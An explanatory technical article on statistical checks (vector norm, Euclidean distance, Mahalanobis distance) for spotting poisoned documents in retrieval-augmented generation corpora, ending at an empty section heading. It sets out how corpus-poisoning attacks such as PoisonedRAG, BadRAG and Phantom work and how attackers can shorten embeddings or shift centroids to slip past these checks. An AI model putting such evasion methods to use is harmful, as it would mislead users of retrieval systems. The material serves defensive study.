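# Norm and Euclidean-distance checks for poisoned embeddings, and the assumption of isotropic data

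## What is a poisoned document, and how can its embedding be checked?

A poisoned document is one that someone has planted in a searchable collection to mislead the system that searches it. Norm checks and L2-distance checks are simple statistical tests for spotting such documents from their embeddings, the vectors of numbers into which a model turns texts. A norm check flags a document whose vector is unusually long. An L2-distance check flags one whose vector is unusually far in a straight line from the average of clean documents. Neither test accounts for how much more clean documents vary in some directions than in others. Ignoring these differences is best only if clean documents are isotropic, meaning that they spread equally in all directions. If they spread much more in some directions than in others, a very unusual document can still pass both tests.

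Such tests are mainly used today in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a language model answers questions using documents fetched from a collection.

### Embeddings, retrieval and RAG

Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*. The passage that answers it calls Sauron a villain, so a keyword search has trouble finding it. A model that has learned to place "bad guy" near "villain" does better. The paper's model turns each text into a vector of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space.

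A retriever is the model that embeds queries and documents and returns the documents whose embeddings match the query best. Many retrievers, theirs included, rank documents by the inner product of the two vectors. For a query embedding $q$ and a document embedding $x$ this is

$$q^\top x = \|q\|\,\|x\|\cos\theta ,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$ and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. A document can therefore score well by pointing the same way as the query, by having a long vector, or both. Other retrievers use cosine similarity, which is $\cos\theta$ alone, so that length no longer counts. If all vectors have length 1 the two rankings are the same.

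Karpukhin and colleagues embedded about 21 million Wikipedia passages in advance, so at search time the system only had to embed the question. This also helps a defender, because the vector needed for a check already exists and scoring it takes very little computation.

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, attached this retriever to a language model and named the combination. During training, their system fetched the five or ten passages with the largest inner products and joined them to the query as the model's input. The workflow has changed little since. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*: the retriever picks the top $K$ texts, the system puts them in a prompt with the query, and the language model answers from that prompt. By default,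 such a system treats the retrieved evidence as reliable, as *TRIS* (2026) points out, and an attacker can exploit this.

### Corpus poisoning

Corpus poisoning means adding documents to a searched collection so that they appear in search results and mislead the system. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied it for search in general in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They considered passages that would appear for a broad range of queries and could be added to open platforms such as Wikipedia or Reddit, where anyone can write.

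*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on RAG that targets specific questions. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, such as that the head of OpenAI is Tim Cook, and tries to make the language model give that answer. The attacker can add a few texts to the collection but can't read the rest of it or query the language model. The attacker knows the retriever's inner workings in the white-box setting but not in the black-box setting. The white-box setting is realistic when the retriever is a public download. With five planted texts per question in a collection of millions, the attack succeeded about nine times in ten.

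Zhang and colleagues list two goals an attacker may have besides producing a false answer. The attacker may want to make the system refuse to answer certain questions, or refuse whenever a particular phrase appears. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers medical collections, where a planted document might contain bad treatment advice or somebody's personal details. The attacker in this paper can query the retriever and see the embeddings it produces, but cannot alter the retriever.

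Older research on data poisoning studied attacks that corrupt a model's training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. In corpus poisoning, as Zhong and colleagues stress, the attacker changes only the collection, and the retriever stays the same. This makes the attack easier, because editing a web page that a large company's customers will later index is much easier than corrupting the training of a model the company releases. It also helps the defender, because the attacker can choose where a document lands in the embedding space but cannot change the space itself, so clean documents keep the positions they had before the attack.

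### Score, threshold and error rates

Xian and colleagues describe a defender whose situation fits most of these checks. A company runs a RAG service and wants to screen documents from public websites before adding them to its collection. It has full access to its own retriever and a reference set of documents that it presumes are clean. In Xian and colleagues' setup, the reference set consists of clean documents associated with the queries that the company wants to protect.

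To run the check, the defender embeds the reference set and computes from it whatever the score requires, such as an average. The defender then scores every reference document, with a higher score meaning a more unusual document, and sets a threshold at a high quantile of these clean scores. Xian and colleagues use the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the clean scores do not exceed. The check scores each new document by the same formula and flags it if the score is above the threshold.

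The same procedure can be used with scores that don't come from embeddings. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses it to set a threshold for a score based on how improbable a text's wording is under a language model. Thresholds can also be set without a quantile. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) embeds the text that the language model generates, measures Euclidean distances from the centre of those embeddings, and applies Grubbs's test, a standard test for whether one value in a sample is an outlier. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines an embedding score with scores for wording and blocks a document at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

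A check's detection rate is the share of poisoned documents it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean documents it flags. A threshold at the 95th percentile sets the false-positive rate at about 5%, provided that new clean documents resemble the reference set. The detection rate then depends on where the poisoned documents land. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned documents but also flags more clean ones, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

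One collection that Zou and colleagues attacked holds 2,681,468 clean texts. Screening it at the 95th percentile would falsely flag five per cent of them, or about 134,000, in a search for five poisoned texts per targeted question. The 99.9th percentile, which *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) takes as the upper edge of the clean range for a different kind of score, would reduce the false alarms to about 2,700. The stricter threshold works only if poisoned documents score far above nearly all clean ones.

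### Three scores, and a cloud of points in two dimensions

Write $x$ for the embedding of the document under test, $\mu$ for the mean of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix, which records how they spread. The norm check uses the length of the vector, measured from the origin:

$$\|x\|_2=\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2+\dots+x_d^2}.$$

The L2-distance check uses the straight-line (Euclidean) distance from the mean:

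$$\|x-\mu\|_2 .$$

The Mahalanobis distance also starts from the mean but rescales each direction by how much clean data vary along it:

$$D(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)} .$$

Some papers, Xian and colleagues among them, leave out the square root. That changes the numbers but not which documents exceed a given quantile.

All of this is easier to see if embeddings have two numbers instead of 768, so that every document is a dot on a sheet of paper. Suppose the clean documents form a long, thin cloud that slopes upwards to the right. Its mean, the average of all the dots, is its centre, at $(4, 3)$. The variance of a coordinate is the average squared deviation from the mean: 2.65 for the horizontal coordinate and 1.60 for the vertical one. The covariance measures how the two coordinates vary together. Here it is 1.80, and positive, because dots further to the right also tend to be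 higher up. The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with, as Etherington (2021) explains in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere:

$$\mu=\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}2.65&1.80\\1.80&1.60\end{pmatrix}.$$

The long axis of this cloud runs four steps to the right for every three steps up, and the short axis is perpendicular to it. These two directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them, 4 for the long axis and 0.25 for the short one. The standard deviations are therefore 2 and 0.5, so the cloud is four times as long as it is wide.

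Now take a document whose embedding is $(3.1, 4.2)$. Its norm is $\sqrt{3.1^2+4.2^2}\approx 5.2$. The step from the mean to the document is $(-0.9, 1.2)$, so its L2 distance is 1.5. This step runs straight across the cloud, and one standard deviation in that direction is only 0.5. The document is therefore three standard deviations from the mean, which gives a Mahalanobis distance of 3.

We need thresholds to judge these numbers. If the clean dots follow a normal distribution, their squared Mahalanobis distance follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension, so the 95th percentile of $D$ is 2.45. The shape of the cloud also determines the percentiles for the other two scores. The table compares the document with two more points, both on the long axis.

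| Point | Norm | L2 distance from mean | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.1, 4.2), beside the cloud | 5.2 | 1.5 | **3.0** |
| (5.2, 3.9), inside the cloud | 6.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| (7.36, 5.52), near the tip of the cloud | **9.2** | **4.2** | 2.1 |
| Threshold (95th quantile of clean scores) | 8.3 | 3.95 | 2.45 |

Bold marks a score above its threshold. The first two points have the same L2 distance from the mean, so no L2 threshold can separate them, even though clean documents are nearly 70 times as dense around the second as around the first. Only the Mahalanobis distance flags the first point, which lies beside the cloud. The norm check misses it because its length is more typical than the second point's.

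The norm and L2 checks flag the third point, but the Mahalanobis check lets it through because clean documents do stray that far along the cloud. They are about ten times as dense there as at the point beside the cloud. If the third point were a poisoned document, the two simpler checks would catch it and the Mahalanobis check would miss it. A low density of clean documents is evidence of something unusual, but a poisoned document need not lie in a low-density region. Nearly all of the 5% of clean documents that the L2 check wrongly flags are at the two ends of the cloud.

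We can also picture the Mahalanobis distance by squeezing the paper along the cloud's length and stretching it across the cloud's width until the cloud is round. Ordinary distance on the reshaped sheet is Mahalanobis distance on the original, which Karpukhin and colleagues describe as L2 distance "in a transformed space".

To account for the shape of the cloud, the defender has to estimate its covariance matrix from the reference set. This matrix has three distinct entries in two dimensions and 295,296 in 768 dimensions. Xian and colleagues stabilise the estimate by shrinkage, mixing it with a multiple of the identity matrix so that it can be inverted safely. The L2 distance needs only the 768 numbers of the mean, and the norm needs only a threshold. This simplicity is part of why distance from a centre is still used. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) includes it as one of five warning signals, measured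 from the centre of the batch of documents under inspection. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) measures it from the centre of the whole corpus, using cosine instead of straight-line distance.

### Why a poisoned document need not lie far out

Outlier tests suit attacks that have to push data to extremes, which corpus poisoning may not need to do. Zou and colleagues derive what they call the retrieval condition, which requires the embedding of a poisoned text to be similar to that of the question it targets, since otherwise the text never reaches the language model. Clean documents that answer the same question are retrieved because they meet the same condition. The attacker therefore has a reason to aim for a region where ordinary, relevant documents may already lie, and the angle to the query gives no reason to move away from the mean. Extra embedding length helps the attacker when the retriever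 uses inner products, so a norm check could detect it there, but length makes no difference under cosine similarity.

A defender still has some chance of detecting a poisoned document, because a document can be similar to a query without being similar to clean documents. Xian and colleagues found that even the best clean matches can lie far from their query, at an angle of around 70 degrees for one widely used retriever. A poisoned document can beat those matches by lying in the gap between the query and the clean documents. That gap may contain hardly any clean documents and yet be no further from the mean than anything else in the collection, like the point at $(3.1, 4.2)$.

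## How do checks on distance from the centre work, and how have they fared?

Checks on distance from a centre are older than RAG. Computer-security researchers used them from the 1990s onwards to spot unusual program behaviour and network traffic. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) describes the usual procedure, which was in effect the L2-distance check with a fixed radius as its threshold. The defender wants to know whether an item comes from a region where normal data are sparse. Estimating the density of the data everywhere takes many examples in high dimensions, but the mean is stable even there, so distance from the mean served as a substitute that needed fewer examples.

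The same check later became a filter for poisoned training sets, and most of the evidence on its weaknesses comes from that work.

### The sphere and the slab

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) studies classifiers that sort items into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The attacker adds examples to the training set to make the classifier commit as many errors as possible. The defender discards outliers, a step known as data sanitisation, and then trains on the rest.

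Each example has a vector of features $x$ and a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. Write $\mu_y$ for the mean of the class with that label and $\mu_{-y}$ for the mean of the other class. The sphere rule and the slab rule keep these examples:

$$\mathcal F_{\text{sphere}}=\{(x,y):\|x-\mu_y\|_2\le r_y\},$$

$$\mathcal F_{\text{slab}}=\{(x,y):|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y\}.$$

The sphere rule is the L2-distance check, with a separate centre and radius $r_y$ for each class. The slab rule limits how far an example may be from its own class mean, measured only along the line that joins the two class means. In two dimensions, the sphere rule keeps the points inside a disc, and the slab rule keeps those inside a strip perpendicular to that line. A point can lie anywhere along the strip and still satisfy the slab rule, so Steinhardt and colleagues used the two rules together.

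### What the certificate bounds

A filter that stops every known attack may still fail against the next one. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated a limit on the damage that any attack could do to a given filter on a given dataset. They measured damage by the classifier's average loss on new data, where the loss is a penalty for examples that the classifier gets wrong or only barely right. If there are $n$ clean examples and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, this loss is at most about

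$$\min_\theta\big[A(\theta)+\epsilon\,W(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $A(\theta)$ for its average loss on the clean examples and $W(\theta)$ for its highest possible loss on any example that the filter permits. The second term assumes that the attacker puts all the poison at the permitted point where the loss is highest. The bound is approximate because it assumes that the dataset is large enough for losses on training data and new data to be similar, and that the filter doesn't remove clean examples that the classifier needs.

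This certificate bounds the harm that poisoned examples can do, not the share of them that the filter catches. The bound can be low even if every poisoned example passes the filter, as long as no permitted point can do much harm.

The harm that permitted points can do varies widely between datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of handwritten ones and sevens, each with 784 pixels. With a defender who knew the true class means, the strongest attack left the classifier's error at 4% or less, even with poison amounting to 30% of the clean data, and the certificate's upper bound was 7%. IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews, each represented by which of 89,527 words it contains. Against the same kind of defender, 3% poison raised the error on IMDB from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's greater vulnerability to its many irrelevant words, which enlarge the permitted region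 without moving the two classes further apart.

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, later quantified this explanation. They measured the gap between the class means, the spread within the classes and the length of the region open to the attacker, all along the direction in which a clean classifier separates the two classes. On MNIST-1-7, the gap was about six times the spread, and the open region was about four times as long as the gap. On Enron, a set of emails labelled as spam or not, the gap was barely larger than the spread, and the open region was roughly a hundred times as long as the gap. The sphere and slab rules shortened that region considerably, but 3% poison still raised the error on Enron from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with a rise from 2.9% to 34.8% without the rules. Suya and colleagues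 stress that they have shown a correlation and not a cause, though their theory for simple distributions also supports the explanation.

### Five filters against an attacker who knows them

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, later a journal paper, widened the test to five filters.

| Filter | Discards an example if |
|---|---|
| L2 | it is far from its class mean in a straight line |
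| Slab | it is far from its class mean along the line joining the two means |
| Loss | a classifier trained on all the data fits it badly |
| SVD | much of it lies outside the few directions that hold most of the data |
| k-NN | its fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

They write that the L2 filter "treats all dimensions equally", while the slab filter treats only one direction as relevant. Each filter computed its statistics from the clean and poisoned data combined and removed 5% of each class.

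Earlier attacks failed against these filters, which their designers had mostly ignored. Koh and colleagues then designed attacks with knowledge of the defence. They ran each attack against every filter separately and judged it by its result against the most effective one. Even against that filter, 3% poison raised the error on Enron from 3% to 24% and on IMDB from 12% to 29%. Error rose less on the image datasets, from about 1% to 8% on Dogfish, a set of dog and fish pictures, and hardly at all on MNIST-1-7. The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data and the test examples.

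Koh and colleagues call the L2 filter essential, because without some limit on distance an attacker can change the classifier arbitrarily. The slab filter lowered the error by a few more percentage points, and the SVD and k-NN filters made almost no difference. A tight cluster of poisoned points easily evades the k-NN filter, since each point has the others as close neighbours.

One reason so many poisoned points stayed inside the sphere is that the L2 filter scores each point on its own. On IMDB, 3% poison means 750 points. If they all sit at one spot, each gets about the same score as it would alone, but together they affect the classifier far more than a single point would.

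Distance checks also get weaker as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose clean points vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1, in 784 directions. Squared deviations add up, so a typical clean point lies about $\sqrt{784}=28$ from the mean, even though it is seldom more than 3 from it in any given direction. A filter that keeps typical clean points therefore needs a radius of at least 28 or so. A poisoned point can then match the mean in 783 directions and lie 28 from it in the one that matters for classification.

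These hypothetical data are isotropic, so rescaling each direction by its variance would change nothing. For a related reason, Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would be enough. They argue that even a perfect model of clean data cannot prevent an attacker from skewing the statistics of a distribution as ordinary as a multivariate normal.

### When the poison moves the centre

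Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true class means in the experiments for their MNIST-1-7 certificates. A real defender usually has to estimate the means from data that may include poison, and every poisoned point pulls the estimate towards itself.

Suppose a class has $\epsilon$ poisoned points for every clean one, all at distance $D$ from the clean mean, and the filter has a fixed radius $r$. The poison moves the estimated centre towards itself by $\epsilon D/(1+\epsilon)$, which leaves the poison at a distance of $D/(1+\epsilon)$ from the new centre. It passes the filter if this distance is at most $r$, so poison that passes the filter can move the centre by at most $\epsilon r$.

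Poison making up 3% of the data can shift the centre by 3% of the radius. This is consistent with Koh and colleagues' finding that an attack on the Enron dataset did nearly as well when it ignored the shift. But a small fraction of the radius can be large compared with the spread of the data in one direction. In the example with 784 directions, 3% of the radius is 0.84 of a standard deviation.

When Steinhardt and colleagues made the defender estimate the class means from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%, compared with at most 4% when the defender used the true means. The poison had moved one class mean far enough to change the direction of the line between the two means, which rotated the slab. Poisoned points could then lie well outside the region that clean data alone would have permitted, and the sphere did not exclude them. The dataset remained safe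 with 5% poison or less.

If the defender keeps updating the centre as new data arrive, an attacker can carry out this attack more gradually by submitting items just inside the accepted region, each of which moves the centre a little further. Kloft and Laskov calculated how far $i$ such items can move a centre that started as the average of $n$ normal ones. The centre moves by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii if the detector averages everything it has ever accepted, but it can move by $i/n$ radii if the detector keeps a fixed memory of $n$ items to follow changes in normal behaviour. With $n=1{,}000$, a shift of three radii takes at least 19,000 items in the first case and 3,000 in the second. Replacing the stored item nearest to each new arrival also allowed steady movement, which became faster as the number of dimensions grew.

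Those figures apply when the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share $\nu$ and the detector keeps accepting all normal items, the expected shift levels off at $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, which is about 0.05 radii when the share is 5%. This agrees with the limit of $\epsilon r$, because $\nu/(1-\nu)$ is the number of poisoned items per clean item.

For a RAG system, the risk depends on which documents the defender averages. Five poisoned texts can easily move the centre of the handful of documents retrieved for one question, though they cannot noticeably move the centre of a collection of 2.7 million. If half of that handful is poisoned and lies close together, the centre falls midway between the poisoned and clean groups, and distance from it does not show which group is which. If most of the handful is poisoned, the clean documents look like the outliers. *Trustworthy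 RAG* is exposed to this problem because it measures distance from the centre of the batch under inspection.

A clean reference set stops an attacker from moving the centre, but the attacker may still be able to place harmful examples inside the sphere. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied a classifier that updates after every example, with class means computed from data that the attacker could not alter. They proved that if the sphere around either class mean is large enough to contain the origin, the attacker can quickly steer the classifier towards any target, because the sphere contains short vectors pointing in every direction. They also proved that no number of poisoned examples will reach the target if both spheres are small enough to lie wholly on the side that doesn't help the attacker. However, a small radius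 also discards clean examples, which slows learning. The best results mostly came from keeping 70% or 90% of the data.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the slab rule did best overall and a plain limit on vector length did worst. Distance from the class mean beat the length limit on three datasets but not on IMDB. IMDB is the most relevant to retrieval because they represented each review as a 100-dimensional text embedding rather than a list of its words.

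### Distance from the centre in retrieval

All of these results predate the current work on RAG and concern simple classifiers. In a training set, the sphere limits how much each accepted example can influence the classifier. The L2-distance check is less useful for retrieval because a planted document does its damage when the language model reads it, and its distance from the centre no longer matters once it has been retrieved.

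*Semantic Chameleon* tried the idea on two collections: 96,561 Wikipedia articles from a dataset called FEVER, and 67,941 questions and answers from Security Stack Exchange, a forum on computer security. For a document embedding $x$ and the corpus centroid $m$, which is the mean of all the embeddings, the score is

$$d(x)=1-\cos(x,m).$$

If all embeddings have length 1, cosine distance from the centroid ranks documents in the same order as Euclidean distance, because $\|x-m\|^2=1+\|m\|^2-2\|m\|\cos(x,m)$. It also ignores the direction in which a document lies from the centroid, so two documents at the same angle from the centroid get the same score.

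The planted documents gave harmful advice on security topics and came in pairs meant to be retrieved together for a chosen query. The paper measured detection by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most flags are correct and most poisoned documents get flagged. The best F1 score for distance from the centroid was 0.182 on Wikipedia and 0.014 on the security forum. If the check had found every poisoned document, these scores would mean about one flag in ten was correct on Wikipedia and about one in 140 on the forum.

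The paper attributes the gap between the two collections to their vocabulary. Instructions for bypassing a login stand out in an encyclopaedia but look ordinary among questions about security. A company that tests such a check on Wikipedia could therefore badly misjudge how well the check will work on its own technical documents.

Even the figure for Wikipedia is less encouraging than it looks, because none of the nine attacks there succeeded by the paper's definition. Success required the planted documents to stay hidden until the chosen query came, but they also appeared for most harmless queries. On the forum, one of the nine attacks succeeded, so the check performed better on the collection where every attack had failed. These results are exploratory, as the paper says, with only nine attacks per collection. The paper gives false-positive rates for two other scores but not for this one,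 so the check can't be compared fairly with others. The paper's strongest score ignored position and compared how often a document appeared for sensitive and for harmless queries. It reached 0.632 on Wikipedia and 0.171 on the forum.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) also uses a measure other than distance from the centre. It warns that a detector relying on embeddings alone may confuse poisoned documents with relevant clean ones, and instead checks how probable a document's words are.

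*GuardRAG* (2026) still uses embeddings but examines how the retrieved documents group together. In 896 of 900 cases, drawn from three attacks and three datasets, the poisoned documents lay closer to one another than to the clean ones. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents in a single group. Tight clustering, which defeated the k-NN filter on training sets, therefore helps to reveal poisoning here. However, an attacker who needs only one poisoned document per question leaves no cluster.

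## When does the length of an embedding reveal a poisoned document?

A norm check catches only attackers who have a reason to make their vectors long. They have that reason if the retriever ranks documents by inner product and one document has to match many different queries.

### Why length helps a passage that must match many queries

The query's length is the same for every document, so under the inner product only a document's length and its angle to the query affect the ranking.

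For a single query, a small angle is usually enough. It is harder to make one passage appear for $n$ different queries $q_1,\dots,q_n$, because they point in different directions and the passage cannot be close to all of them. The attacker's natural goal is then a high average score:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^\top x=\bar q^\top x=\|\bar q\|\,\|x\|\cos\bar\theta ,$$

where $\bar q$ is the mean of the queries and $\bar\theta$ is the angle between that mean and the passage. The best direction for the passage is the direction of $\bar q$. Once it points there, only a longer vector can raise the score further.

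Suppose an attacker targets 25 queries whose embeddings have length 1 and are all at right angles to one another. A passage embedding that points along their mean has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$ with each of them. If the best clean document for each query has a cosine of 0.5 and an embedding of length 1.7, its dot-product score is 0.85. A planted embedding of the same length scores 0.34 and loses on every query. It needs a length above 4.25 to win. Real queries overlap more than these, which reduces the length needed, but the attacker still needs a longer embedding as the queries become more varied.

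A longer vector scores higher only for queries less than 90 degrees away from it. The attacker is also limited to lengths that the retriever produces for some text, because the attacker writes the text and not the vector.

### Capping the length

The use of vector length against corpus poisoning goes back to Zhong and colleagues. Their clearest case was Contriever, a public retriever trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with Wikipedia as the collection, a single planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84% of the test questions. Against a version of Karpukhin and colleagues' retriever trained on the same dataset, a single passage reached the top 20 for almost none. Zhong and colleagues also plotted embedding lengths, and those of ten passages planted against Contriever were far greater than those of ordinary Wikipedia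 passages.

They then used this difference to blunt the attack rather than to flag documents. Their defence, norm clipping, shortens every vector longer than a cap $\alpha$ to exactly $\alpha$ and leaves its direction alone:

$$x_{\text{clip}}=x\cdot\frac{\min(\|x\|,\alpha)}{\|x\|}.$$

The paper prints the fraction upside down, which would make long vectors even longer, but its description and results fit the version above. The table shows how the cap affected an attack with 50 planted passages. Retrieval accuracy was measured on the same retriever without an attack, and an attack succeeds on a question if at least one planted passage is in the top 20.

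| Cap $\alpha$ | Attack success (%) | Retrieval accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 99.4 | 56.7 |
| 2.25 | 7.2 | 52.4 |
| 2.00 | 3.2 | 52.6 |
| 1.75 | 0.6 | 53.4 |
| 1.50 | 0.2 | 52.2 |
| Near 0 (cosine similarity) | 0.0 | 49.8 |

A cap of 1.75 almost eliminated the attack and reduced accuracy by 3.3 percentage points. The example with 25 queries shows why the attack mostly fails under this cap. The planted passage, clipped to a length of 1.75, scores only 0.35, while the clean document scores 0.85. To outscore the clean document, the passage would need a cosine of about 0.49 with each query, and no vector can have that cosine with all 25 perpendicular queries.

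Capping vector length at 2.25 lowered accuracy by 4.3 points. The cap changes only vectors longer than 2.25, so some of the clean passages that answered questions must have been longer than that. A norm check with a threshold of 2.25 would have flagged them. Clipping is less severe because it keeps them in the collection, where they can still appear in results.

### Normal lengths depend on the retriever

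Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the attack and extended it to seven retrievers, all of which rank by inner product. They measured vector lengths on ArguAna, a collection of 8,674 texts from debates, using a version of the attack that uses no queries and instead targets the centres of groups of documents.

| Retriever | Ordinary passages | Planted passages | Ratio |
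|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 1.69 | 8.51 | 5.0 |
| Dragon+ | 65.65 | 70.87 | 1.08 |

On Contriever, the planted passages were five times as long as ordinary ones. On Dragon+, a newer and more accurate retriever, they were only 8% longer. Whether a check can detect that smaller gap depends on how much clean lengths vary. The 5.2 difference would stand out if clean lengths had a standard deviation of 1, but not if it were 5. A threshold set for one retriever also cannot be reused on another, since a length of 60 is ordinary on Dragon+ but far above normal on Contriever.

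The L2-distance check would also catch the Contriever passages. If we take Li and colleagues' figures as averages, the mean of the clean embeddings is at most 1.69 from the origin. A planted vector of length 8.51 is therefore at least 6.8 from that mean, while clean vectors are on average at most 3.4 from it. For Dragon+, bounds calculated the same way do not separate the two groups.

Contriever, the retriever with the large gap, was also easier to attack. When planted passages made up 0.01% of the collection, or about one passage in ArguAna, the attack reached more than 80% of test queries on Contriever but had little effect on Dragon+. Li and colleagues suspect that the difference in length helps explain the difference in robustness, but they left a proper test for later work.

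Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) tested nine retrievers in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. They found that retrievers using the inner product were more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity, and that their attack did better on models where it produced longer vectors. They could not explain why some models, such as Contriever, give certain texts very long vectors. If this pattern holds generally, the norm check works best on the most vulnerable retrievers, and results from Contriever, which many papers on corpus poisoning use, probably overstate how well the check would work on other models.

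### An attacker who avoids long vectors

Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested an attacker who knows about the norm check. They used a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, a collection of about 8.8 million web passages with questions from Bing users. The attacker planted ten passages aimed at questions about one concept, such as Harry Potter, and had only a sample of those questions. The defender removed every passage whose vector was longer than the longest clean one, so the check had no false positives.

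This filter worked well against the ordinary attack, whose passages had embeddings that were too long. Ben-Tov and Sharif then changed the attack to penalise embedding length as well as reward similarity. With the filter in place, the new attack's planted passages reached the top ten for 9.6% of questions that the attacker had not seen, compared with roughly none for older attacks. The shorter embeddings got past the filter but matched fewer questions, as expected from the inner-product argument.

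The check weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Ben-Tov and Sharif expect that an attacker could exceed 9.6% by finding a better balance between length and similarity. But their threshold was very lenient, because it was set by the longest of millions of clean vectors, and an attacker can use any length below that. A threshold at the 99.9th percentile would limit attackers to shorter vectors, but it would falsely flag about 8,800 of the 8.8 million passages.

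### Attacks that do not need length

Zhong and colleagues warned that attacks on a narrower set of queries might be harder to detect by their norms. Many attacks on RAG target one question at a time, the narrowest possible set. The mean query $\bar q$ is then the question itself, and a passage that closely matches its meaning already has a small angle to it.

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 attacks against Contriever twice, ranking documents once by cosine similarity and once by inner product. They had another purpose, but the experiment is also a useful test of this argument. Length helps only under inner product, so the difference between an attack's two results indicates how much it relies on length.

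On Natural Questions, switching from cosine similarity to the inner product barely changed the success rate of Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG attack, which targets single questions. The black-box version rose from 61% to 63%, and the white-box version stayed at 63%. The same switch raised BadRAG's success rate from 35% to 81% and Phantom's from 0% to 97%. Both of these attacks try to make the system refuse every question that contains a certain phrase. Length should matter for them because they need one passage to match many questions.

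AgentPoison also targets every question containing a phrase, but it succeeded 99% of the time under both measures. Its attacker chooses the phrase so that questions containing it get similar embeddings. The passage can then have a small angle to all of them without being longer. Whether a passage needs the extra length depends on how widely the targeted questions spread in the embedding space, not on how many there are.

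When Zhang and colleagues added five correct texts per question to the collection, some attacks on single questions also did better under the inner product. The success rate of CorruptRAG-AS rose from 13% to 46%, even though its attacker has no access to the retriever and so could not have optimised the vector's length. Its texts may have had longer vectors than the correct texts they competed with, but the published results do not include the lengths.

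The wording of a passage also matters. The passages that Zhong and colleagues planted were mostly gibberish, and a language model could distinguish them from Wikipedia text almost perfectly. An attacker who is free to write gibberish can search for a text with a very long vector. An attacker who must write fluent prose has fewer texts to choose from, and their vectors are more likely to have ordinary lengths because the defender learns the normal range from fluent prose.

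Requiring a poisoned passage to carry a message restricts it less than requiring it to be fluent throughout, because only the message has to make sense. Zhong and colleagues tried passages that began with a fixed sentence of misinformation. On Contriever, one such passage was retrieved for 12% of questions and a set of ten for 60%, compared with 84% and 98% for unrestricted passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif's passages also began with a fixed message, and their vectors were still conspicuously long on inner-product retrievers.

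### Embeddings of length 1

Some systems divide every embedding by its length before storing it. All vectors then have length 1, so a norm check gives every document the same score. Clipping also has no effect unless the cap is below 1, and then it shrinks all embeddings equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

Distances still carry information, but only about angles. For two vectors of length 1,

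$$\|x-y\|_2^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2x^\top y=2-2\cos\theta .$$

Two embeddings of length 1 are a distance of 1 apart at 60 degrees, about 1.41 apart at right angles, and never more than 2 apart. A planted document therefore can't lie far outside the collection, however strange its text is.

The L2-distance check can still work on embeddings normalized to length 1, but only if the mean of the clean embeddings lies away from the origin. The check then separates documents by their angle to the mean. If the clean embeddings point equally in all directions, their mean is at the origin and every document, clean or poisoned, is exactly 1 away from it, so the check is as uninformative as the norm check.

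A defender could measure the lengths of the embeddings before the system normalizes them. That would catch texts whose vectors happen to have unusual lengths, or texts that an attacker had prepared for an inner-product system. But an attacker who knows that the system uses cosine similarity has no reason to produce a vector of unusual length, because length doesn't affect the similarity score.

Setting all lengths to 1 prevents attacks that rely on length, as the last row of the clipping table shows. But the attacker had optimised those passages for the inner product, so that row does not show that cosine similarity is safe. When Ben-Tov and Sharif designed passages for E5, a retriever that uses cosine similarity and so ignores length, ten passages advertising an invented phone brand reached the top ten for 76% of unseen questions about buying a phone.

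### Thirteen attacks against a norm check

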